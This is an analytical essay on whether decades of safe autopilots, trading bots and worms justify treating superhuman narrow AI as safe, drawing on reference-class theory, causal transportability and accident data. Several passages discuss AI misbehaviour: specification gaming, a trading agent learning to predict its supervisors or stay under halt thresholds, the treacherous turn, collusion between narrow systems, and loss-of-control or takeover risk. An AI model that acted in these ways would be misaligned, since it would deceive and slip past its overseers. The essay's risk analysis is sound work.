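# Does the safety record of past automation carry over to superhuman narrow AI?

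## What the argument from past automation says

Machines have acted without step-by-step human approval for decades. Autopilots hold airliners on course for most of a flight, trading programs buy and sell shares faster than anyone can read the prices, and computer worms copy themselves from machine to machine. Such systems have contributed to deaths, lost fortunes and knocked networks offline, but none has caused a global catastrophe. Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) find that record reassuring. They expect a narrow AI system, meaning one built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, to be about as safe as existing automation if it stays narrow, even if it works unsupervised and does its task better than any human.

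*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records one speaker's related argument that narrow systems are verifiable and controllable, that they can solve valuable problems without adding dangerous general abilities, and that many distributed narrow systems are safer than one concentrated superintelligence. The idea also matters for law, because if the strictest limits apply only to general AI, a narrow system is exempt from them however capable and independent it is. This exemption is the narrow safe harbor, and the record of older machines is probably the most concrete evidence its defenders can cite.

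### Written rules and learned behavior

The older systems mostly run on rules that people wrote. A simple trading bot might buy a hundred shares when the 50-day average price rises above the 200-day average, and sell them when it drops below. A basic autopilot compares the altitude the pilot set with the measured altitude, then uses a formula to calculate how far to move the tail surfaces. A worm scans for other computers, tries a particular software flaw on each, installs a copy of itself wherever the flaw is open, and repeats. An engineer with the code can trace a single action back to the lines that produced it and change them. The overall result can still be unpredictable; a worm's programmer, for example, may have no idea how far it will spread.

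AlphaGo, the program from the company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was made differently. Nobody at DeepMind wrote down how to play Go that well, because nobody knew. AlphaGo is built around neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a board position into an output such as a move. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) explains in *Keep the Future Human* that a training algorithm checks how small changes to the weights affect a numerical score, shifts them in the direction that improves the score most, and repeats this a huge number of times. In Go the score comes from winning. A blog post, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, describes the process more simply, saying that the program plays itself over and over until what started as a learning algorithm ends up as a Go-playing one.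 The post compares this with a formula that might help decide parole, which could be one line of arithmetic. People call both of these "narrow algorithms", so the term covers a very wide range of systems.

A learned system does whatever raised its score in training, which can differ from what its designers intended. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention a well-known case in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A boat-racing program learned to score points by circling one area and hitting the same targets forever, so it never finished the race. No programmer wrote a rule for going in circles. The dispute is about learned superhuman optimizers, which are systems that have learned to maximize a score in this way and do so better than the best people.

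### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre grades AI systems on autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). By full artificial general intelligence he means a system that matches or exceeds the best humans on all three, and he wants governments to prevent it. He thinks the most acute risks come from the combination of the three.

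Among systems that don't combine autonomy, generality and high capability, Aguirre lists three sorts as the "least problematic". These are systems that are autonomous but neither general nor very capable, such as an auction bidding bot; general but neither autonomous nor capable, such as a small language model; and capable but narrow and "very controllable", such as AlphaGo. He expects systems with two of the properties to be more widely useful but riskier, with "major efforts to manage" the risk. He doesn't call any of these systems inherently safe. He writes that being more of a tool only means that a system isn't inherently *unsafe*, and he compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger.

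Aguirre's appendix names financial trading bots as an example of strong autonomy, and it defines strong intelligence as matching human experts at the tasks a system does best. A learned system that trades without supervision and beats the best traders therefore has two of the three properties. The argument from past automation needs to cover this combination, but neither the bidding bot nor AlphaGo provides much evidence about it. The bidding bot is autonomous but lacks the capability, while AlphaGo has the capability but operates in a setting where people can easily keep control.

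Aguirre's policy proposals are more lenient on liability than on safety standards. He offers a safe harbor in which developers who can show that a system is narrow would face ordinary fault-based claims instead of strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm whether or not anyone was careless. His example is self-driving cars, which would stay under the considerable regulation they already have. Under his safety standards, a system strong in two of the three properties would need registration before training, then independent audits and an approved safety case (a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below a set level) before release. In footnotes, he warns that an expert virology system should probably face closer scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive, and that pushing very hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others.

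Other papers draw the line in slightly different places. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the same three properties and rates the risk of losing control of a better-than-human self-driving car as negligible, because the car's generality is low. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is a little more guarded. It says that people might operate narrow agents safely if limits on the agents' capabilities make the risk small enough, but that some risk would remain and narrow systems might collude.

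### The inference in premises

Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. Past narrow automation, over decades of use, has caused no catastrophe.
2. New narrow systems, including learned ones that outperform people, are like the old ones in the respects that matter for catastrophe.
3. So new narrow systems will probably cause no catastrophe either.

This is reasoning from a reference class, the group of past cases people use to estimate what will happen in a new one. Insurers estimate a driver's risk the same way. The form of reasoning is fine, and hardly anyone would reject the first premise outright. But whether that premise is true depends on what "catastrophe" means, so an assessor has to define the word before looking at the record.

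Whether past automation counts as safe depends on how much harm the bar allows, so an assessor who sets the bar after reading the record can get either answer. If the bar is billions of dollars in damage, past automation has already failed to meet it. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that computer worms did damage on that scale. If the bar is human extinction, past automation passes, but so does every other technology, which makes passing weak evidence of safety.

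*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 document, defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. The 2025 document is mainly about general-purpose AI, but its definition also works for narrow systems and sorts the old cases fairly well. An autopilot can cause a terrible crash, but the airline can still ground the fleet. An exchange can cut off a trading bot. The worm is harder to classify because its author often can't call it back, although other people can patch the flaw it uses.

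The definition sets no minimum for deaths or financial losses, so anyone who cares about scale must add a threshold. It also leaves out harm that people do with a system they fully control, which is presumably the worry behind Aguirre's remark on virology. An assessor who fears such harm should name it separately, because a clean record on loss of control wouldn't show that it is unlikely.

### Where the two sides part

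The main dispute is over the second premise, and one tempting way to settle it is by definition. Aguirre distinguishes a program's scope (where it applies), its behavior (the sort of thing it does) and its results (the particular outputs). He argues that conventional software can surprise people with its results but generally not with its scope or behavior. For example, a top chess program plays moves that no human could predict, but it still only plays chess. He then defines an AI system as narrow if it is about as predictable as ordinary software and keeps to a similarly limited range of activity.

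If "narrow" means that, narrow AI resembles the old machines by definition, at least in predictability. But the definition can't show whether a given learned system fits it. The boat-racing program had exactly one task, and it still didn't behave as its designers intended. Training a system for a single job makes its purpose narrow, but people have to check whether its behavior is as predictable as that of older software.

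Narayanan and Kapoor give the best-known general case for continuity. They call AI a "normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They mean that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest effects on the economy and society will take decades to arrive. A normal technology can still be a major one, since they count electricity and the internet as normal. They offer this view as the median outcome, attach no probabilities to it and leave out military AI.

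Their thesis is about AI as a whole, so narrow systems are the easy case for them. In the 2026 essay they come close to making the argument from past automation directly. They point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have been "superhuman" for years, and that society absorbed them, largely because defenders had the tools too. They concede that the wider history of worms and other internet attacks was neither smooth nor painless.

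Others think that learned superhuman systems form a new class, for which the record of past automation is a poor guide. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, after which present estimates of what AI can't do would stop mattering. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a later reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI doesn't belong in the same reference class as electricity, because earlier technologies complemented human thinking and AI emulates it. It also argues that if failed predictions of upheaval in the past were enough to rule out upheaval now, nothing could ever change more than things have changed before.

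Both replies are about general AI, though, and don't automatically apply to narrow systems. An argument about self-improvement, for example, doesn't apply to a trading system that can't redesign itself. To cover narrow systems, the new-class view needs a reason why competence at a single goal could be dangerous by itself. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) comes closer to giving one. It studies agents that pursue objectives about outcomes, and gives conditions under which virtually any such objective leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. Simple or random behavior is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from extraordinary competence.

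If that is right, we would expect decades of harmless simple machines whether or not highly competent ones are dangerous, so the old record tells us little about the question. But the result is mathematical and applies only where its assumptions hold. The paper also finds that limiting capabilities by the right amount averts the catastrophe and still yields valuable outcomes. A defender of narrow AI could reply that confining a system to one task is such a limit, and for some tasks that may be true.

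### Four candidate differences

To go beyond the general positions, an assessor has to identify specific features that new systems may have and past automation lacked. There are four main candidates.

Speed here means acting faster than people can follow or intervene. It is the least novel of the four, since trading bots and computer worms have always had it. If speed makes learned systems more dangerous, it probably does so in combination with something else.

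Open-ended search means trying actions or designs from a range that the designers have not specified in advance. The simple trading bot has two moves, both written in its code. AlphaGo examines far more possibilities, but its search is still closed because the rules of Go fix every legal move. A program that can write and run arbitrary code can do open-ended search, because it can try actions its designers never specified.

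Adaptivity means changing one's own behavior in service in response to experience, which is narrower than learning in general. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a critique of AI law, quotes an OECD phrase about systems that vary in their "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment", where "after deployment" excludes earlier training. AlphaGo did all its learning before its match against Lee Sedol, and its weights stayed fixed during play, so the system that played was the one DeepMind had tested.

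Strategic competence means choosing actions by predicting how other actors, including overseers, will respond. AlphaGo predicts its opponent's moves on the board but does not model its engineers. A trading system that learns how rival traders react comes closer to strategic competence, and the worry is that it could also learn to predict the exchange's supervisors. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well only until it is strong enough that it no longer has to.

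By these definitions, AlphaGo poses little challenge to the second premise, despite its strength at Go. A learned trading agent that keeps updating itself in a live market, among competitors and under regulatory oversight, would challenge that premise much more.

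## Choosing the class of past systems to compare with

Suppose an investment firm is about to switch on a trading agent. The agent learned to trade in simulated markets, where training rewarded profit. It beats the firm's best traders and will place orders without human approval. The risk manager wants to estimate the chance that the agent will cause a disaster, and starts by looking up how similar systems have behaved.

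It is hard to decide which past systems count as similar to the agent. The agent is software, and people have run software for over seventy years, nearly all of it without serious harm. It is also a trading bot, and trading bots are a much smaller class with a worse record. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices in which automated high-frequency trading may have played a part. The agent is also a trained optimizer, and most of those have a short history outside games and simulations. Finally, it is superhuman at its task, but the best-known superhuman systems play chess and Go, where winning can't harm anyone.

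All four descriptions are true. Depending on which one the risk manager picks, they will get a tiny probability of disaster, a larger one, a guess based on a few years of use, or no usable figure.

### The reference class problem

Any individual thing has many properties and so belongs to many classes, and the event we care about may be common in one class and rare in another. The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in the nineteenth century, and philosophers now call it the reference class problem.

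The classic answer, given by the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach in 1949, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, explains the rule with a neighbor's dachshund named Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas and we know nothing more, we can put the chance that Flint has fleas at 5%. If we also have a reliable figure for dachshunds and it differs, we should use that one. More generally, we must give up an inference from a class if we learn that the individual also belongs to a subclass where the share is different. Thorn follows the philosopher John Pollock in calling this "subset defeat".

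The rule gives the risk manager a partial answer. Trading bots are a subclass of software with their own record of market disruption, so that record overrides the safety record of software in general, which includes seventy years of harmless word processors and payroll programs.

But neither "trained optimizer" nor "trading bot" is a subclass of the other. The new agent belongs to both, and there are hardly any statistics on systems that do. In Thorn's example, 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live to twelve. A dachshund is both, but we have no figures for dachshunds. Reichenbach advised making no judgment in such cases. Thorn finds that too strict and thinks it reasonable to put the dachshund's chance between 40% and 60%. A later paper, *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argues that an informative conclusion is often possible even without statistics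 for things that belong to both classes.

That may work for dogs, but for the trading agent it requires assuming that combining two features creates no danger that neither has alone. Combinations can create such dangers, as when two drugs that are each safe are deadly together, and Aguirre's worry about AI is mainly about combinations.

Changing what we mean by "probability" doesn't solve the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem arises for versions of the theories that define probability by equally possible cases, logical support, physical tendency or degree of belief, although many people have treated it as a defect only of the theory that defines probability as frequency in a class. The accounts that avoid the problem, he argued, leave it unclear why probability should guide our actions. Hájek thinks part of the puzzle is resolved if we treat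 every probability as conditional on something. The chance of disaster *given that the agent is a trading bot* can then differ from the chance *given that it is a trained optimizer* without contradiction. The risk manager still has to decide which of the two to act on, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

### Many predictions and a single case

More data does resolve the reference class problem for some kinds of prediction. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, consider a hospital that uses statistical models to predict which of its thousands of patients will return within twelve weeks. Suppose two models both match the data in every group the hospital has checked but disagree about many individual patients. The hospital can pick out the patients on whom the models disagree and wait to see how many return. If one model gave those patients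 a 30% chance of returning on average, the other gave 10%, and 12% return, the hospital knows that the first model is wrong about that group and can correct it. Repeating this shrinks the disagreement, so two equally well-supported models can't keep disagreeing widely about a large share of the patients.

None of this gives the right probability for one particular patient. Nobody else is like her in every way, so any class we compare her with must include people who differ from her. We have to choose which differences to ignore, and different choices give different probabilities. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wanted classes so uniform that dividing them further would not change the rate, but Roth and Tolbert note that nobody can verify this uniformity with finite data.

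A company with ten thousand trading agents could use the hospital's method for everyday failures, such as orders that exceed a loss limit, because they happen often enough to count. It couldn't use the method for a catastrophe that has never happened, because two classes of past systems can imply very different chances of such an event and there are no outcomes to check the estimates against.

So for the risk that matters most here, statistics alone won't pick the class. The assessor needs some knowledge of causes.

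### Does the difference change the chance of harm?

Roth and Tolbert retell a story from the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of a Washington social club. A white woman at the club gave Franklin her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were Black and few of the members were, so her guess had some statistical basis. But all the attendants wore uniforms, so Franklin's clothes would have been a much better guide.

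The uniform was informative because it was correlated with the job. An assessor of AI likewise needs features that are correlated with harm. This suggests that *a difference between the old systems and the new one matters only if it changes the chance of harm*. To apply this relevance test, the assessor asks what kept the old systems safe and then whether the difference disables that protection.

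The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have made this kind of reasoning precise in their work on transportability, meaning the conditions under which a causal finding from one population holds in another. In one of their examples, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older. If age changes how well the treatment works, and the cities differ in no other way that matters, the Los Angeles average is wrong for New York. The researchers can still use the trial by taking the effect in each age group and reweighting it by New York's ages:

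P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z), summed over all age groups z

Here P(y | do(x), z) is the chance of outcome y in Los Angeles when researchers give treatment x to people of age z, and P\*(z) is the share of New Yorkers of that age. The left side is the chance of y in New York when people there are given x.

Now suppose the cities differ in language skills instead, and language skills have no effect on the treatment. The Los Angeles result then carries over without correction. A long list of differences between old and new automation therefore doesn't show by itself that the old safety record fails to carry over. An assessor has to show where each difference enters the chain of causes that leads to harm.

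John Norton, a philosopher of science, reaches a similar conclusion about induction in general. If a few samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, a chemist can safely conclude that all bismuth does, but it would be foolish to conclude that all wax melts at 91°C because a few samples do. The two inferences have the same form, but the first is good because samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" covers many different mixtures. On Norton's material theory of induction, facts like this justify an inference. So the length of a record can mislead, since one sample of bismuth is better evidence about bismuth in general than a large number of wax samples is about wax.

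The record of decades of trading bots without a catastrophe carries over to a new system only if whatever kept the bots safe still applies. Perhaps they were safe because exchanges could halt trading. Exchanges can halt a learned agent's trading too, so on this explanation the record carries over fairly well, unless the agent discovers how to do damage while staying just under the limits that trigger a halt. Perhaps they were safe because engineers could read the rules and fix them. Then the difference between the bots and a learned agent matters a great deal, because nobody can read a neural network's weights that way. Or perhaps the bots weren't good enough at anything to cause a catastrophe, in which case superhuman skill removes that protection.

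These explanations can all be partly true, and we can't determine from the safety record alone how much each contributed. Engineers have misjudged this before, as when the Ariane 5 rocket failed while running code that had flown safely on Ariane 4.

### Did the feature vary in the record?

Pearl and Bareinboim's formula also makes it clear when old data run out. If the Los Angeles trial enrolled nobody over seventy, it contains no estimate of the effect on people over seventy, and researchers can't fill the gap by enrolling more thirty-year-olds. That gives a variation test: *the record can inform us about a feature only if the feature varied within it.*

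Some trading bots trade once a day and others thousands of times a second, so an investigator can compare them to see whether the fast ones cause more trouble. The effect of adaptivity is much harder to study this way. If nearly all the old bots ran on fixed rules, even another century of their trading would be almost no evidence about agents that change their own behavior while in use.

The record can show how a feature affects safety only if that feature sometimes varies on its own. Suppose every fast bot traded on an exchange with automatic halts and every slow one traded on an exchange without them. The fast bots might look safe only because of the halts, and the record wouldn't show how they behave without them.

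The harder problem is that the outcome hasn't varied. If no bot of any kind has caused a catastrophe, comparing fast and slow bots can show only which kind causes more small accidents. Whether small accidents tell us anything about catastrophes depends on having a theory that connects them. As Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, astronomers have such a theory for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as the energy of the impact rises, so they can estimate the frequency of huge impacts that nobody has ever seen. They can do this because an asteroid impact is a purely physical process. There is no comparable law for estimating the frequency of global disasters from the small market disruptions that trading agents cause.

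### Picking a class to get the answer

People who skip these tests can get almost any result they like by choosing the right class. Thorn describes the extreme case, a "gerrymandered" class made up of Flint and all the dachshunds that died before the age of twelve. Flint belongs to this class, it is narrower than "dogs", and almost none of its members reach twelve, but this doesn't justify concluding that Flint will die young.

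The same trick works for AI, though it is usually less obvious. Someone who wants a reassuring answer can compare the trading agent with "automated tools under human control", and so assume without saying so that people will keep control of it. Someone who wants an alarming answer can instead compare it with more intelligent species displacing less intelligent ones, even though the agent may have no ability outside the market.

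One remedy is to put many classes on the table and show what each implies. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff did this in 2023 for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI). Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects figures for six classes and gives reasons for and against each. These are the results over fifty years:

| Reference class | What the figure measures | Range | Weighted average |
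|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a far more intelligent species | Share of other species that go extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.69% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% |
| Threatening inventions of the past | Chance of human extinction | 0.61 to 6.33% | 3.94% |
| AI systems to date | Chance that a system kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.104% | 0.0718% |
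| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | near 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% |
| Governments and corporations | Share of resources they control | 4.7 to 50% | 20% |

Freitas-Groff concludes that reasonable starting estimates for human extinction from AGI by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Critics of the method call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other with the class it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that readers can at least see which class they must rely on to get a high or a low estimate. Readers who give more weight to what humans did to other animals should be more worried.

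In the row on past inventions, the estimated risk varies about tenfold depending on how the inventions are counted. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the observed rate is zero. To avoid claiming that the risk is exactly zero, Freitas-Groff starts from a standard assumption about unknown rates, called a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. After *n* inventions without an extinction, this gives an estimate of 0.5/(*n* + 1). The low figure of 0.61% corresponds to counting about 81 separate inventions, and the high figure of 6.33% corresponds to grouping the same history into about seven broad categories.

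These numbers are about general AI, so they aren't estimates for a narrow trading agent. Freitas-Groff also presents them as rough, and some of the arithmetic looks wrong. The average given for AI's future share of the economy (30.5%) is below the bottom of its range (34.3%). The rows on AI systems and past inventions are the closest to the argument from past automation, and their averages differ by a factor of about fifty. Freitas-Groff describes the extrapolation behind the AI systems row as a "tenuous and poor fit".

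I would still rather argue with a table like this than with a single class that someone chose in private.

### Calling AI unprecedented

The opposite mistake is to discard the whole record because the new system is unique in some respect. Every system is unique in some respect, so the same argument could be used to discard the record for any system. Anyone who uses it freely comes close to the skepticism about learning from experience that the philosopher John Danaher finds in some arguments about AI doom.

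The theory of reference classes gives a reason not to always use the narrowest class. The narrowest class contains only the new agent, and its disaster rate is either 0 or 1, but nobody knows which. If we always used that class, we would have to ignore every record of past systems. The philosopher Henry Kyburg therefore proposed that vague information about a narrow class shouldn't replace more precise information about a wide one when the two are compatible. In Thorn's example, 25% of Californians have a university degree, and all we know about southern Californians is that their figure is between 10% and 40%. Since 25% falls within that range, Kyburg's rule allows us to keep using it as the probability that a southern Californian has a degree.

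By the same reasoning, knowing nothing about superhuman trading agents is no reason to discard the record of ordinary trading bots. This supports continuity, but only within limits. Thorn argues that Kyburg's rule and its main rivals are too permissive because they allow some inferences from the wide class that they should block. An assessor may also know something about the narrow class. If the old bots were safe because engineers could read their rules, and nobody can read the new agent's, there is reason to expect a different rate even though nobody can say what it is.

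Although Narayanan and Kapoor argue for continuity in general, their essay on risk probabilities says that for existential risk from AI, "there is no reference class, as it is an ...". They add that this is a matter of degree. Insurers' estimates for car accidents might vary by 20% with the choice of past data, which is good enough for insurance. Geopolitical events are harder. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, but could also be grouped with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such classes can help with geopolitics, but think extinction from AI is a much harder case. They argue that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose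 control of it.

This is consistent with their later essay, which uses the history of electricity and computers mainly to predict how fast AI will spread and how institutions will respond. They also allow that past technologies can give qualitative insight into AI risk. But if extinction from AI has no usable reference class, past systems can't support a low estimate of its probability any more than a high one, so the clean record of autopilots doesn't show that it's unlikely. A defender of narrow AI can use that record only to argue about smaller, more familiar harms, such as a market collapse, for which comparable cases exist.

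Continuity arguments are also prone to miss unprecedented change, and *AI Is Not Normal Technology* uses chess to illustrate this objection. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov, the world champion, would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2, then lost the rematch the following year. The success of Levy's first forecast had made the reasoning behind both forecasts look more reliable than it was.

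The objection works against extrapolation from past observations alone, but not against extrapolation with a good model, which is how astronomers can predict larger impacts than any they have observed. It also gives us no reason to expect a large change, though we shouldn't rule one out just because we have only seen small ones.

### A continuity forecast put to the test

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made a forecast that lets us check this style of reasoning. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They reasoned that such events have a lot of irreducible error, meaning randomness that no forecaster can remove, and that skilled people are already close to the limit. They made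 the same prediction, separately, about persuading people to act against their own interests.

The record at the time supported their view. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024, then by 8.9, then by 17.7, and by 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, when the essay came out. Anyone extending that trend would have expected people to stay far ahead.

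The lead was 1.25 points by spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The summer gap could easily be chance, since a gap at least that large would turn up about 93% of the time if the teams were equally good. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). On a different benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the best systems about level with superforecasters, people with exceptional track records. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports doubting AI forecasters only a year earlier and now calls them close to human performance, though de Neufville works with a company that builds them.

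This doesn't refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. Matching a team of professionals isn't meaningfully outperforming one, and four of the ten professionals in the summer comparison individually beat every bot. An AI's victory in the Cup doesn't settle the matter either, because the Cup covers many kinds of events, not only geopolitics. The prediction also has no deadline, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they would need to specify how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

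*AI Is Not Normal Technology* was therefore premature in describing the forecasting prediction as already falsified. But the essay also cited a projection that AI would reach parity by mid-2027, and parity seems to have come about a year sooner, so even a critic of continuity was relying on too slow a trend. Todd (2026) finds the same pattern more widely in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares forecasts with eighteen months of AI progress and reports that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. The superforecasters' excellent record on geopolitics was a poor reference class for their forecasts about AI.

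The part of the prediction that rested on a cause has held up so far. If randomness sets a ceiling and people are near it, bots should catch up and then stop. Two seasons with a gap close to zero fit that explanation, but they would also fit if bots were on their way to overtaking people. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) already describes AI as equal to or better than top humans on traditional questions, but notes that researchers still need to learn how well this carries over to other kinds, such as conditional forecasts. A clear and lasting lead over teams of professionals would be strong evidence against such a ceiling.

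Even a confirmed ceiling would only modestly reassure the firm with the trading agent. Markets are full of randomness too, so a superhuman trader might predict prices only slightly better than a person. But Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for tasks where speed gives machines a decisive advantage, and trading is often one of them. Their forecast was also about skill, and an agent can do a lot of damage without predicting much better than people do.

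## Reading the record of trading bots, autopilots and worms

An accident count means little unless we know how much the system was used. Safety analysts call this exposure and measure it in units such as flight-hours, miles or system-years (one system running for one year). The aviation industry has counted its exposure since the first jets. Nobody keeps a comparable count for trading bots or computer worms, so their past safety is much harder to judge.

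### Autopilots

At the heart of an autopilot is a control law, a formula that turns an error into a correction. Suppose the pilot has selected an altitude of 35,000 feet and the instruments read 34,900. A simple control law multiplies the difference by a constant, called the gain, to get a target climb rate:

target climb rate = gain × (selected altitude − measured altitude)

With a gain of 5 per minute, an airplane that is 100 feet too low should climb at 500 feet per minute. The computer uses another formula to calculate how far to move the control surfaces on the tail, based on the difference between this target and the actual climb rate. As the airplane climbs, the altitude gap shrinks and the target climb rate falls toward zero, so the airplane levels off at 35,000 feet. The computer repeats these calculations many times a second.

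Engineers set an autopilot's gains before the airplane enters service. The gains may vary with speed, but the autopilot looks them up in a table the engineers wrote. Apart from rare experiments such as the adaptive autopilot on the X-15 rocket plane, autopilots don't change how they fly based on earlier flights.

Engineers also limit how much the autopilot can do with the controls. The software caps the climb rate and bank angle, and the pilots can overpower the autopilot or switch it off. If the sensor readings conflict, or the airplane gets into a state the autopilot can't handle, it disconnects and sounds an alarm, and the crew has to fly the airplane.

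Some of the worst accidents involved poor coordination between crew and autopilot. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended. The crew didn't understand what was happening and raised the nose until the wings lost lift. The plane hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. At Nagoya in 1994, the copilot of a China Airlines Airbus accidentally triggered the mode for aborting a landing. The pilots pushed the nose down to land while the autopilot adjusted the tail to raise it. The plane crashed, killing 264 people.

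Crews also rescue airplanes, and a successful rescue may never appear in the accident statistics. A working group of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry studied 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 incident reports and observers' data from 9,155 ordinary flights. It credited autopilots and related systems with a significant part of aviation's "impressive safety record". It also noted that crews still had trouble using these systems, and that pilots' actions had prevented an accident in some of the major incidents. Werfelman (2022) reports in *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* that the FAA was preparing new guidance because of persistent "vulnerabilities of flight crew automation management", and that the draft suggested more manual flying.

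So the operating record reflects how the machine and the crew perform together. Official policy is consistent with this. The FAA has published a recommendation for airlines to stress that responsibility for the flight path "remains with the pilots at all times". Nobody knows what the record would look like if autopilots had flown for decades with no one to take over. The accidents that crews caused would not have happened, but the autopilots would have had to handle alone every emergency that a crew resolved.

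Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports 1,969 million flight-hours and 998 million departures from 1959 to 2025, with 645 fatal accidents and 30,434 deaths on board. That is one fatal accident for about every three million hours. But these hours include time when pilots flew by hand, and the summary has no separate figure for autopilots. One of its 36 accident descriptions for 2025 mentions an autopilot. In that accident, a United Airlines 787 changed altitude abruptly after the autopilot disconnected, and someone was seriously hurt.

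Even this record depends on what Boeing counts. Boeing leaves out jets built in the Soviet Union, its successor states and China. It also leaves out Air India Flight 171, which crashed in June 2025 and killed 241 people on board, because the international group that classifies accidents had not yet classified it. Boeing counts 67 onboard deaths in 2025, so including the crash would more than quadruple that year's total but barely change the long-run average.

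The average also doesn't show how much safety has improved. The Flight Safety Foundation cites Boeing data showing more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five by 1969. Boeing reports that the fatal accident rate fell by another 60% over the last two decades. Autopilots don't account for all of the improvement, since the FAA's working group also points to devices that warn pilots about terrain. The industry also learned much of what it knows from crashes. Learning this way is workable when each failure destroys one airplane, but it wouldn't work for a machine whose first serious failure was a catastrophe.

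The harm stayed limited partly because an autopilot controls so little. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) says that the harm current AI can do is limited to the power people put directly in its control. A failing autopilot can crash only its own airplane. If a whole airplane model has a fault, regulators can ground it, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The paper also describes how a good safety record can make staff complacent, so that they gradually drift away from written procedures. A long run without accidents may therefore overstate how safe a system is now.

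### Trading bots

A quoting bot offers to buy and sell the same share at slightly different prices and earns the difference. If it estimates that a share is worth $20.00, it might offer to buy at $19.99 and sell at $20.01. If someone then sells it 500 shares, it lowers both prices by a cent, which makes it more likely to sell and less likely to buy. It stops buying if its holding reaches the position limit its owners set, say 5,000 shares.

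An execution bot carries out a decision a person has already made, such as selling a million shares by the end of the day. It splits the order into small pieces, because one huge order would push the price down. It might follow a rule that its sales never exceed a tenth of the shares traded in any minute.

Several safeguards exist outside these rules. A firm's software can reject an order that is too large or too far from the market price before sending it, and an exchange can halt trading. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) describes a milder safeguard at the New York Stock Exchange. When a share's price moved by a set amount, generally between 1% and 5%, the exchange suspended automatic trading in it for a fraction of a second to a minute or two. A human market maker could use the pause to find more buyers or sellers.

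The brakes haven't prevented some expensive failures. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index dropped by about 9%. *Heterogeneous Criticality in High Frequency Finance* puts the length of the episode at 36 minutes. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost roughly $460 million in about 45 minutes after it deployed faulty software. Earlier that year the exchange operator BATS listed its own shares at $15.25. According to Golub and colleagues, a burst of orders drove the price down to $0.0002 within 1.5 seconds, and BATS withdrew the shares from trading the same day.

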